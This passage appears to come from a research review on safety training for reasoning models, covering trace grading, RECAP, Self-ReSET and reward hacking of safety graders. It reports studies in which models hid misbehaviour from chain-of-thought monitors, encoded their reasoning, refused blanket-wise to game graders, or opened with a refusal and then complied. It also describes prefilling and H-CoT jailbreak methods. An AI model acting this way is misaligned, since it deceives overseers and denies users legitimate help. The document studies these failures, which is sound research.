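Each part runs from 0 to 1, and all have equal weight by default. The reasoning reward gives half a point if the trace identifies all the main risks in the request and another half if it contains nothing harmful. The harmlessness reward is meant to cover both the trace and the answer, though the published grading prompt mentions only the answer. The consistency reward measures whether the trace and answer agree, and the usefulness reward is higher when a refusal includes constructive advice.

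GPT-4o does the grading using notes that another model writes for each prompt, such as a list of the risks a good trace should identify. The notes reduced GPT-4o's average error against human scores from 0.16 to 0.10. GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on the reasoning score 90% of the time.

The method also includes a step to protect reasoning ability. At each update it calculates one gradient (the direction in which to change the model's parameters) for safety and another for tasks such as mathematics. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that points against the other one:

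g̃_s = g_s − min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² · g_r

Here g_s is the safety gradient and g_r is the reasoning gradient. If their dot product is zero or positive, the gradients do not conflict and g_s stays unchanged.

The paper's claim that PPO and GRPO make answers safe but not reasoning traces is based on BSA, a benchmark that scores traces and answers separately. The table lists the trace score, then the answer score, for three DeepSeek-derived Qwen models. Like STAR-1, RealSafe-R1 is trained to imitate safe traces.

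| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 11.0 / 51.0 | 24.6 / 71.8 | 38.4 / 85.1 |
| PPO | 23.4 / 94.8 | 46.0 / 97.4 | 12.3 / 98.3 |
| GRPO | 26.6 / 93.0 | 27.3 / 98.8 | 40.9 / 99.9 |
| TARS | 26.9 / 95.0 | 29.4 / 92.4 | 42.6 / 98.8 |
| AlphaAlign | 11.4 / 91.1 | 13.0 / 78.1 | 15.1 / 97.1 |
| STAR-1 | 29.3 / 91.6 | 45.4 / 93.5 | 57.0 / 97.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 31.1 / 95.1 | 54.9 / 98.3 | 63.4 / 99.6 |
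| SAVeR² | 30.6 / 95.8 | 77.9 / 98.9 | 76.3 / 99.8 |

After GRPO, the 14B model's answers were almost perfectly safe, but its trace score was only 2.5 points higher than before training. PPO improved the same model's answers but lowered its trace score by 26 points. But PPO did much better on the 7B model, so it doesn't reliably make traces worse.

These two baselines are not a clean test of answer-only rewards, because their reward was a single judgement of whether "the response" was safe, which may have included the trace. TARS and AlphaAlign are better tests because their safety rewards depend only on the answer. TARS improved the trace score by 4 to 16 points, much less than it improved the answers. AlphaAlign, which rewards a known refusal phrase, left the smallest model's trace score almost unchanged and cut the other two models' trace scores by about half or more.

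Imitation looks better here than in the comparisons of final answers. On the 14B model, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 had far higher trace scores than any of the reinforcement learning baselines, which makes sense because the examples in both datasets contain careful reasoning. The advantage doesn't hold under prefilling, at least for STAR-1. In the SARA paper's tests, training on STAR-1 reduced DS-Qwen3-8B's share of safety-aware traces under prefilling from 53.4% to 35.5%.

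SAVeR² has a large lead on the 7B and 14B models, but RealSafe-R1 scored slightly higher on traces on the 1.5B model. SAVeR²'s reward is close to what BSA measures, so a high score partly shows that training achieved its stated goal. Training also starts with SFT on 100 examples that teach the model to assess, identify, justify, refuse and redirect, in that order. But the rewards matter too, since a combined trace and answer score on BSA fell from 78.0 to 52.1 without the reasoning reward and to 47.9 without the consistency reward.

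The team also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its trace score on BSA rose from 38.0 to 73.0, and its answer score rose from 94.6 to 98.8. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had a trace score of 48.9. This suggests the approach can work on a very large model, though more than a quarter of the traces still failed.

### Does the trace decide the answer?

Improving a reasoning trace makes a model safer only if the trace affects what the model does. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that the trace often has little effect. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, using 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones that resemble harmful requests.

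They first trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using only its internal state at the first token of the trace. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first word itself was almost useless for prediction. Most of the signal appeared as the model finished processing the prompt, before it generated any text.

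This finding seems to conflict with the SARA paper's claim that models barely separate harmful from harmless prompts before the trace. But a trained classifier can find a signal that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. Ri and colleagues also predicted whether the model would refuse, not whether the prompt was harmful.

Even when the answer can be predicted early, the trace may still affect it, because the model's state could lead it to write a certain trace that then produces the answer. The team therefore cut traces off at various points and sampled eight answers from each shortened trace. They measured the variation among the eight answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refused. This value is 0 when all eight agree and would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin toss. After 20% of the trace, it was already below 0.2 for every model.

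They also had three frontier models label each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. To test whether a switch affected the answer, the team sampled 100 answers from the point just before it and 100 from just after. In 71% to 92% of cases, the refusal rate didn't change significantly. When it did, it nearly always moved in the same direction as the text, so real deliberation happens but is rare.

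Switching reasoning off changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Switching it on did not make any model both safer on harmful prompts and more helpful on harmless ones.

Safety training did not make the traces more deliberative. Ri and colleagues applied six training methods to the four models:

- STAR-1, SafeKey, R1-ACT and ThinkSafe, which use SFT
- STAIR, which starts with SFT and then trains on preference pairs
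- RAPO, which starts with SFT and then uses GRPO with rewards for both the safety reasoning and the response

ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train on the model's own text, reduced both the total number of switches and the number that affected the answer. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use outside traces, also reduced the total but left the number that affected the answer about the same. The team left R1-ACT out of this analysis because it had failed as a defence.

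Of the six, only RAPO uses on-policy reinforcement learning of the kind discussed here, and the written findings on deliberation don't discuss it separately. The study doesn't include TARS, RECAP, SARA or SAVeR². It is good evidence that existing imitation and preference methods don't produce deliberation, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

A model that changes its mind less often isn't always worse, either. If it correctly recognises a dangerous request in its first sentence, it has nothing to reconsider, and SARA's reward encourages this early recognition.

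The result is also more consistent with the prefilling experiments than it may seem. Peng and colleagues made several models less safe by replacing only the start of the trace. If the first fifth of a trace usually settles the outcome, that is where tampering should do the most damage and where a reward for early recognition would be most likely to change the answer.

### The case against grading traces

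Developers also use traces to find out what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that monitorability, or how well someone reading the traces can detect misbehaviour, may be fragile under different training procedures.

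A model whose traces are graded might learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour, as OpenAI argued when it hid traces from its safety judge. The developer would then have the same problem and one fewer way to notice it.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises several experiments in which something like this happened. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that penalising bad reasoning during reinforcement learning led models to write innocent-looking traces while still exploiting their tasks. McCarthy and colleagues found in the same year that penalising particular strings led models to encode their reasoning. Direct grading is not the only cause, since Haskins and colleagues found in 2026 that models could learn to leave misbehaviour out of their traces just from training on documents that described a monitor.

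Other 2025 work cited in the paper found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a chain of thought, because they have to write the reasoning down to succeed. That protection is weaker for ordinary refusals. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that a model usually needs little or no visible reasoning to refuse or comply, so it could change the text of the trace and still do either. A long task that involves planning and tools would leave it less freedom to do so.

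OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that leaving traces ungraded doesn't guarantee that they are accurate or informative. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found in experiments on school mathematics that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, even with no monitor and no pressure on the trace.

Keeping graders away from traces has also proved difficult. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some traces during reinforcement learning. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid grading traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* welcomes the disclosure and calls for outside checks on whether AI companies have enough evidence for their safety claims.

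Anthropic has had similar accidents, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post warns that misleading traces could hide intentional misbehaviour or make it look like a mistake. The effect could also spread to later models if developers start their training with traces from the affected models. The post adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitoring traces, so the accidents did not undermine the company's main safety argument.

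We can learn less from these accidents than from a planned experiment, because it is hard to tell how much effect the grading had without a matched version of the same model whose traces were never graded.

### Where the disagreement lies

Supporters of trace grading can reply that answer-only training isn't neutral. The SARA experiments show that it changes traces substantially on normal prompts, and AlphaAlign's results suggest that it can make them worse. If training will alter the trace anyway, a developer might prefer to choose how. But answer-only training affects the trace only indirectly, so it doesn't reward a model for making its reasoning look better than its behaviour.

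A stronger reply is that the incentive was different in the experiments on hidden misbehaviour, where the model could still earn a reward by exploiting its task and the penalty on the trace gave it a reason to conceal this. SARA's two rewards both favour safety. A model that writes a perfect trace and then gives a harmful answer receives about half of the available reward, while one that is safe throughout can receive all of it. Concealment therefore offers no advantage as long as the answer grader recognises the harm, but the incentive to conceal returns if the grader misses some kinds of harm.

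Neither SARA nor SAVeR² tested whether this habit spreads to other tasks. A model that learns to write approved reasoning about harmful requests might do the same when it cuts corners on a coding task, where a developer would want to see its actual reasoning. The SARA paper lists tool use and long-term strategic deception among the things it doesn't cover. Measuring monitorability on such tasks before and after trace grading would address the main objection directly. OpenAI has made this easier by releasing most of the datasets from its monitorability tests (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

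Opponents of trace grading have to accept some harmful content in the traces. A company that runs its own service can keep traces private or filter what users see, so it has little need to train against them. A developer that releases a model's weights can't do this, because anyone can run the model and read everything it writes. The argument for grading traces is therefore strongest for open models and weakest for a company that relies on reading traces to catch misconduct.

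Imitation is a partial solution, and deliberative alignment already uses it to teach the reasoning. The high safety scores of the reasoning traces from RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 suggest that imitation can teach safe reasoning without a grader during training, but STAR-1's poor results under prefilling show the weakness of relying on imitation alone.

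## Can a model learn to recover once its reasoning has gone wrong?

Training can teach a model to recover from bad reasoning, most directly by starting it partway through an unsafe trace and rewarding it for a safe answer. RECAP takes these starting points from another model, while Self-ReSET takes them from the model being trained. In their developers' tests, both made small models considerably harder to jailbreak. Recovery is less reliable when the unsafe reasoning is already long or drifts gradually towards harm.

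### Why ordinary training teaches recovery by chance

A model can learn recovery from an ordinary rollout only if it enters unsafe reasoning and leaves it before answering. Suppose it enters unsafe reasoning in 10% of its rollouts for a prompt and recovers in 10% of those. Then 1% of rollouts contain a recovery, and a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. If all 16 rollouts start inside the unsafe reasoning, the chance rises to 81%.

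The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because a model that avoids unsafe reasoning more often has fewer chances to practise recovering from it. It can do well on familiar prompts and still have little practice recovering when a new jailbreak leads it into unsafe reasoning that it rarely produces by itself.

### How RECAP works

Peng and colleagues designed RECAP after finding that models tend to follow whatever opening someone inserts into their reasoning trace. The method makes the model practise on misleading openings, which the team generates once, before training.

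For each harmful prompt, a 7B DeepSeek-derived model with weak safety training writes five traces. A guard model picks one that it classifies as unsafe, or the least safe of the five if it classifies none as unsafe. The first 500 words of that trace become the opening. For harmless prompts, the team fine-tunes the same 7B model on examples of careful refusals until it refuses too much, then uses its over-cautious traces for the openings.

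During RECAP training, half of the safety-related prompts come with the start of a flawed line of reasoning. The policy writes 16 continuations for each prompt, and the graders score only the final answers. Following the flawed reasoning would lead to a harmful answer or a needless refusal, so the model gets a high reward only if it departs from it. In one example, the user asks how to kill a Python process, and the opening reasoning is that the request is unsafe. The RECAP-trained model then considers what it can offer instead and explains how to stop the process.

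The update applies only to the tokens after the opening, because the model didn't write the opening. Excluding the opening probably makes little difference. All 16 rollouts share the same opening and their advantages add up to zero, so most of the effect on the opening's tokens would cancel out.

### RECAP's safety results

The team trained two DeepSeek-derived models on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without openings. The SFT and DAPO baselines used the same data. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, averaged over three runs.

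| Model and training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT with bad openings | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B**, no safety training | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 60.8 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 |
| DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 68.9 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 |
| **Qwen 14B**, no safety training | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 57.9 |
| SFT | 85.4 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| DAPO | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 67.9 |
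| RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 80.2 |

RECAP scores 18 and 19 points higher than DAPO on tests that insert a bad opening into the reasoning trace, as expected from its training. Its gains of 12 to 18 points on WildJailbreak and Fortress are more useful, because those tests insert nothing into the trace and most people who use a model through an app can't edit its reasoning. DAPO already handled plainly worded harmful requests so well that RECAP had almost no room to improve on them.

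The gains don't seem to depend on one automatic judge. Three people rescored 250 answers and rated 93% of RECAP's as safe, compared with 82% of DAPO's. RECAP also helped the 8B model against attacks that disguise a request as a code-completion task, with 79–85% of answers safe, compared with 52–63% under DAPO.

Peng and colleagues then tried to undo the recovery. In one attack, they let the model recover, told it to ignore the discussion so far, and inserted the bad opening again. After three rounds, the RECAP model still answered safely 97.4% of the time, while the DAPO model had dropped to 69.7%.

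A harsher attack replaced the entire trace with unsafe reasoning, so that the model had to answer immediately. RECAP's two models gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% for DAPO. Because the model writes no reasoning of its own, this test measures whether it can override a bad trace in its answer, not whether it can correct its reasoning. A model could learn to do the former without its traces getting much safer, which fits RECAP's low scores for trace safety.

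### What the openings contribute

The method works only if the openings are bad. A model trained with safe openings from STAR-1 was less safe than one trained with plain DAPO. It could earn the reward by following the opening, so it got little practice at correcting mistakes.

The share of harmful prompts given a prefilled opening also matters. In tests on the 8B model with shares from 25% to 100%, every setting beat plain DAPO, but safety rose and then fell as the share increased. At 100%, the model never practised starting a safe trace by itself. Larger shares also made it less helpful on harmless requests, and the team settled on half.

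Lengthening the openings also helped only up to a point. Between 100 and 500 words, longer openings generally made the model safer, probably because they gave it more to correct. At 700 words, both safety and helpfulness declined.

Peng and colleagues also counted responses with self-reflection, where the model reconsiders the direction of its reasoning. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of the RECAP model's responses contained it, compared with 43.9% for DAPO. When they inserted bad openings, the first reflection came in the first quarter of the model's new reasoning 31% of the time, in the second quarter 32%, in the third 25% and in the last 12%. The model has therefore learned to reflect at later points too, not only as soon as the inserted text ends.

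These counts don't show that reflection made the answers safer. Ri and colleagues found that most changes of direction in other models' traces barely change the answer.

### Self-ReSET and the model's own failures

RECAP's continuations are on-policy, but they start from flawed reasoning written by a different model. That reasoning stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy may be trained to recover from mistakes it would never make rather than from its own.

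Self-ReSET, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, collects starting points from the policy's own failures. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The policy writes 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, as in ordinary DAPO training.
2. A streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token according to whether the trace is safe up to that point. Two suspect labels in a row mark the trace as unsafe, so a single noisy label has no effect.
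3. The training program cuts the trace at the first suspect token and stores the prompt and everything up to the cut in a buffer. The buffer holds 256 of these prefixes, and when it is full, each new one replaces the oldest.
4. In the next step, the policy continues from stored prefixes. The program returns to ordinary prompts only when the buffer is empty.
5. A second guard gives each final answer a reward of 1 or 0, and DAPO updates the policy. For a harmless prompt, a refusal earns 0.

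Cutting at the first suspect token leaves the model near the point where it went wrong, before it has committed to a harmful plan. Recovery is easier there, so a group of rollouts is more likely to include a success that training can reinforce. To keep errors from compounding, the program doesn't store failures from rollouts that began with a stored prefix.

A full buffer holds only four steps' worth of prefixes, so they stay close to the policy's current behaviour. The amount of recovery practice also adjusts to how often the model goes wrong. Frequent failures keep the buffer full, and when failures are rare, the model trains mostly on ordinary prompts. In RECAP, the developer has to choose the share of recovery practice in advance.

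### Self-ReSET's safety results

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, all plainly worded. They compared Self-ReSET with plain DAPO, their own version of RECAP, and SFT on STAR-1. The table gives the percentage of safe answers. The HarmBench column covers plainly worded requests, and the other three cover jailbreaks. "Mixed jailbreaks" is a sample of 200 prompts from a collection covering 20 attack methods.

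| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Mixed jailbreaks | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-derived Qwen 7B**, no safety training | 23.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| STAR-1 | 92.4 | 75.0 | 79.9 | 69.0 |
| DAPO | 86.1 | 70.5 | 81.3 | 66.4 |
| RECAP | 86.9 | 74.9 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 85.1 | 91.3 | 95.6 | 82.4 |
| **DeepSeek-derived Llama 8B**, no safety training | 30.1 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
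| STAR-1 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 72.6 |
| DAPO | 97.3 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 74.2 |
| RECAP | 97.8 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 81.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 98.4 | 94.6 | 97.3 | 87.7 |
| **Qwen3-8B**, no safety training | 63.3 | 56.0 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| STAR-1 | 98.3 | 75.0 | 95.9 | 72.9 |
| DAPO | 89.0 | 82.8 | 89.8 | 62.7 |
| RECAP | 84.7 | 80.2 | 87.9 | 62.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 98.1 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 77.2 |

Self-ReSET had the highest score on every jailbreak set. On WildJailbreak, it beat DAPO by 21 points on the 7B model, 7 on the Llama model and 12 on Qwen3-8B. Its benefit was less consistent on plainly worded requests, and it scored slightly below DAPO on HarmBench with the 7B model. We would expect this if the method mainly helps after a prompt has made the reasoning go wrong.

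Two design choices make the comparison fairer. The final answers were judged by LlamaGuard-3, which was not the grader used in training, so the model couldn't score well just by learning its training grader's habits. Self-ReSET also made only three passes over the prompts, while the DAPO and RECAP baselines made six, which partly offsets the extra training Self-ReSET gets from stored prefixes.

### Deep and disguised failures

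Zhang and colleagues also tested recovery directly. They collected unsafe traces the models had written on WildJailbreak, inserted the beginning or all of each one, and let the trained models continue. The table again gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Model and training | First 50 tokens | First 250 tokens | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 7B**, DAPO | 31.3 | 17.6 | 11.5 |
| RECAP | 38.9 | 21.4 | 14.5 |
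| Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 55.0 | 39.7 |
| **Llama 8B**, DAPO | 52.8 | 35.8 | 22.0 |
| RECAP | 72.4 | 56.9 | 40.7 |
| Self-ReSET | 82.1 | 76.4 | 63.4 |
| **Qwen3-8B**, DAPO | 56.6 | 48.1 | 40.6 |
| RECAP | 60.4 | 45.3 | 40.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

Self-ReSET recovered most often at every prefix length. The paper's description of its recovery as stable across lengths is true only of Qwen3-8B. The 7B model's score fell by almost half between the shortest prefixes and whole traces, and after a whole unsafe trace it still gave a harmful answer about 60% of the time.

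RECAP's success against replaced traces varied widely between two studies. Peng and colleagues reported 98.1% safe answers for an 8B Llama model, while Zhang and colleagues' RECAP version of the same model gave 40.7% after whole unsafe traces. Besides training the model differently, Peng and colleagues tested it on the plainly worded prompts in StrongREJECT, whereas Zhang and colleagues used jailbreaks that had already produced unsafe reasoning. The choice of requests matters because refusing an obviously harmful request after a bad trace is much easier than refusing a disguised one.

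The hardest test was H-CoT, an attack that hides a harmful request inside reasoning that gradually makes it seem less serious. With Self-ReSET, the 7B model answered safely 23.5% of the time and the Llama model 37%. With the baselines, they answered safely at most 3% and 10.5% of the time, respectively. The improvement is large, but the attack still succeeded in most cases.

A likely reason is that Self-ReSET can train only on failures that its guard detects. Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on 2,935 partial traces, using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. It missed 904 unsafe traces, about 31% of all those tested. The guard may never flag reasoning that drifts towards harm without an obvious turning point, which would leave few such examples in the buffer.

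### What the recovery rate measures

Zhang and colleagues summarise recovery with a single measure:

recovery rate = responses with an unsafe trace and a safe answer / all responses with an unsafe trace

Self-ReSET had a much higher recovery rate than the baselines on both WildJailbreak and Fortress. However, the same guard selected its training prefixes and determined which traces counted as unsafe. The recovery rate therefore favours a model trained on the failures this guard can detect, and excludes those it misses.

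The guard's false alarms cause another problem. When it flagged a partial trace, GPT-4o agreed 94.2% of the time, but the figures imply that nearly 90% of the traces in that sample were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have been right almost as often. The guard wrongly flagged about 30% of the safe traces. If only half of the traces had been unsafe, about a third of its flags would have been false alarms.

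When a safe trace is wrongly flagged as unsafe and leads to a safe answer, it counts as a recovery even though nothing had gone wrong. As a model's traces become safer, these false alarms make up more of its flagged traces, which raises its recovery rate. Some of Self-ReSET's advantage in recovery rate may therefore come from reasoning that was safer from the start. The tests with inserted traces are stronger evidence of recovery because every version of the model has to continue from unsafe reasoning.

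The recovery rate also leaves out how often a model's reasoning goes wrong. Suppose one model enters unsafe reasoning in half of its responses and recovers 80% of the time, while another enters it in 5% and recovers 40% of the time. If safe traces always lead to safe answers, the first gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the second only 3%, despite its lower recovery rate.

Finally, a recovery leaves the unsafe text in the trace. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for ways to fool a breathalyser, presenting the request as an intellectual puzzle. The trained model finds the request concerning, then supposes that the user may be a student and starts to go along with it, then reconsiders and refuses. Under the paper's measure, a model that plans harm to the end of its trace and then refuses also counts as having recovered.

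### Other teams' results with RECAP

Two other teams have trained models with RECAP, and both found smaller benefits than its developers did. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own version because the original code wasn't yet public. On an 8B Llama model also used in the original paper, their version beat DAPO by 5 points on WildJailbreak and 7 on Fortress, compared with 16 and 18 in the original. On Qwen3-8B, it scored slightly below DAPO on both benchmarks.

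Differences in training explain part of the gap. Peng and colleagues made one pass over their data, while Zhang and colleagues made six. Zhang and colleagues' DAPO model scored 87.8% on WildJailbreak, 15 points higher than Peng and colleagues' DAPO model, which left RECAP less room to improve. Zhang and colleagues also used a binary reward (0 or 1) instead of a guard model's continuous score. When Peng and colleagues tried a binary reward, RECAP's WildJailbreak score fell from 88.8% to 82.2%, though it still beat DAPO by 9 points. Each team may also have tuned its own method more carefully than the one it was compared with.

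*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* describes a lighter version of RECAP, with 4 rollouts per prompt and much shorter openings. It also uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. In its experiments, training with bad openings made the 14B model's answers safer under prefilling. It didn't do so for the 8B model, whose answers were already almost all safe, and it didn't help either model on ordinary harmful prompts. The comparison didn't include WildJailbreak or Fortress, so it doesn't test RECAP's most useful claim.

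Under H-CoT, RECAP's models answered safely at least half the time in the SARA experiments but only 2% and 10.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different models and judges, so H-CoT scores are useful for comparing methods within a paper but not across papers.

Only Self-ReSET's own team appears to have published results on it, although the code and data are public. An independent test on a larger model, with a different guard to identify unsafe traces, would show how much of its advantage depends on the original set-up.

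### Does the ability carry over?

Recovery training may work best on the kind of disruption it includes. In *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026) used misleading conversations placed before the prompt, rather than a bad opening in the reasoning trace. Under an attack with 16 such conversations, a 14B model trained with GRPO gave safe answers only 19.5% of the time. After training that included similar conversations, the figure was 99.8%.

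The effect on other attacks was smaller and less consistent. The same model improved from 26% to 38% on H-CoT and from 75% to 80% on Fortress, while an 8B Llama model got worse on both. RECAP's results on jailbreaks show that the benefit can transfer more widely, but developers can't assume it will.

Models may also have some ability to recover before such training. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes SafeThink, which monitors a trace as the model writes it and inserts "Wait, think safely" when a safety score falls too low. On one set of jailbreaks, this cut an attack's success rate from 63.3% to 5.7% against a model that reasons about images, without further training. Stepping in during the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough.

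Such a phrase can also be used in training. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* describes a method that finds the step where a reasoning trace starts to comply with a harmful request, replaces it with a safety reminder, and trains the model to prefer the corrected trace. The method reduced harmfulness by more than 30% relative to the imitation and reinforcement learning methods it was compared with. The corrected trace gives the model an example of a successful recovery, whereas in RECAP and Self-ReSET the model has to find one by itself.

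## How do models exploit safety graders?

The exploit researchers report most often is refusing too much. A refusal satisfies almost any safety grader, and the model does not have to judge the request. Some models instead open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for, or produce kinds of harm that the grader tends to miss. Rewarding helpfulness as well as safety removes much of the incentive to refuse everything. Harm that a grader misses is harder to deal with, because different graders often miss the same responses.

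### Why blanket refusal pays

A safety grader rewards harmless responses, which a model can produce without reasoning about the request. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model is asked how to make a Molotov cocktail. An apology, a remark that cocktails are sweet and a blank response would all count as safe.

Suppose every training prompt is harmful and each safe answer earns 1. A model that refuses everything averages 1.0. A careful model that considers each request and answers safely 95% of the time averages 0.95, so training favours blanket refusal. Now suppose half of the prompts are harmless, and the grader scores responses to those prompts for helpfulness, with refusals scoring 0. Blanket refusal averages 0.5. If the careful model scores 0.9 on the harmless prompts, it averages (0.95 + 0.9)/2, or about 0.93.

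Adding harmless prompts doesn't reduce the reward for refusing harmful ones. GRPO compares rollouts within a prompt, so it still rewards the model for refusing harmful prompts and helping with harmless ones. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can earn high reward on both, but refusing and helping still conflict on prompts it finds ambiguous.

In their early TARS runs, Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts. The reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter, whereas in mathematics better performance tends to go with longer responses. The model's reasoning deteriorated, and it refused harmless and ambiguous requests too. Once nearly every rollout earned the full reward, nothing in training pushed the model to start reasoning again.

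### A guard model as the only reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of guard models from Alibaba, measures the same failure. The team trained Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. One version earned 1 if the guard classified both the trace and the answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. Another version had a hybrid reward, which included a helpfulness score h from a separate reward model:

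R = min(−10, h) if the trace or answer is unsafe

R = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal

R = h otherwise

A response with a helpfulness score of 3 therefore earns 3 if it is safe and engages with the request, −5 if it is a refusal and −10 if it is unsafe. The refusal penalty applies even though the training prompts are harmful, so the best strategy is to redirect the user safely.

The table shows results, in percent, with reasoning switched on. Two models not used in training judged safety, and Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness.

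| Reward | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

With the guard as its only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing prompts. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model refused about 2,104 prompts, so it must have refused at least 104 harmless ones, about half of the harmless set. If the rate covers only the harmless prompts, the model refused nearly all of them.

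Yet the model performed about as well on general tasks as before. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems rose from 65.6% before training to 66.3%, and its Arena-Hard win rate fell by only 2 points. It had apparently learned to refuse anything resembling its training prompts, which would barely affect its scores on tests of general ability.

The hybrid reward brought refusals back to their original level and still made the model much safer. Unsafe answers fell by 94% with WildGuard as the judge, but by 70% with Qwen3-235B. Accuracy on the science questions in GPQA also dropped, from 55.9% to 51.2%.

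### Invented evidence and fixed templates

Models that answer questions about images can exploit a grader in more ways, because an automatic check of what an image shows is often crude. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward checked the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusal.
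- The answer-aware reward also looked for keywords from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward added a keyword check for details from the image and a penalty for hallucinations.

A much larger model then judged what percentage of the responses exploited the reward.

| Reward | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
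| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Under the outcome-only reward, models refused harmless questions. Ambiguous questions raised the 2B model's refusal rate from 42.6% to 48.1%. Larger models did better, but even the 32B model gave worse responses than its SFT version in 54.9% of comparisons.

The evidence check backfired at every model size. A model could pass it by mentioning plausible objects, whether or not they supported its answer. In a separate chart-reading task, having a vision-language model check the evidence lowered the exploitation rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different tasks, so the verifier may not explain the difference.

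Another test gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, to see how readily different algorithms would collapse into a template. GRPO's exploitation rate was 48% to 53%, depending on model size. The rate for RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, was 67% to 68%. The paper attributes GRPO's lower rate to its normalisation, which limits the effect of extreme rewards. If only one rollout in a group of 8 contains the phrase, its advantage is +2.65 whether the reward is 5 or 500. But DAPO normalises rewards in the same way, and its rate with the 2B model was 67.2%, so normalisation can't fully explain the difference.

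Yao and colleagues designed some of these rewards to be easy to exploit, so the rates don't show how common the problem is in practice. Their experiments still show that training can make responses worse while the reward rises. Under the outcome-only reward, the quality of the 2B model's responses fell by about one point on the judge's ten-point scale.

### Reward overoptimisation

Researchers had measured this pattern in text models several years earlier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, which made true quality cheap to measure. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised a policy against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

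R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Under the formula, the improvement falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Larger proxies and more preference data led to better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training but overoptimised by about the same amount.

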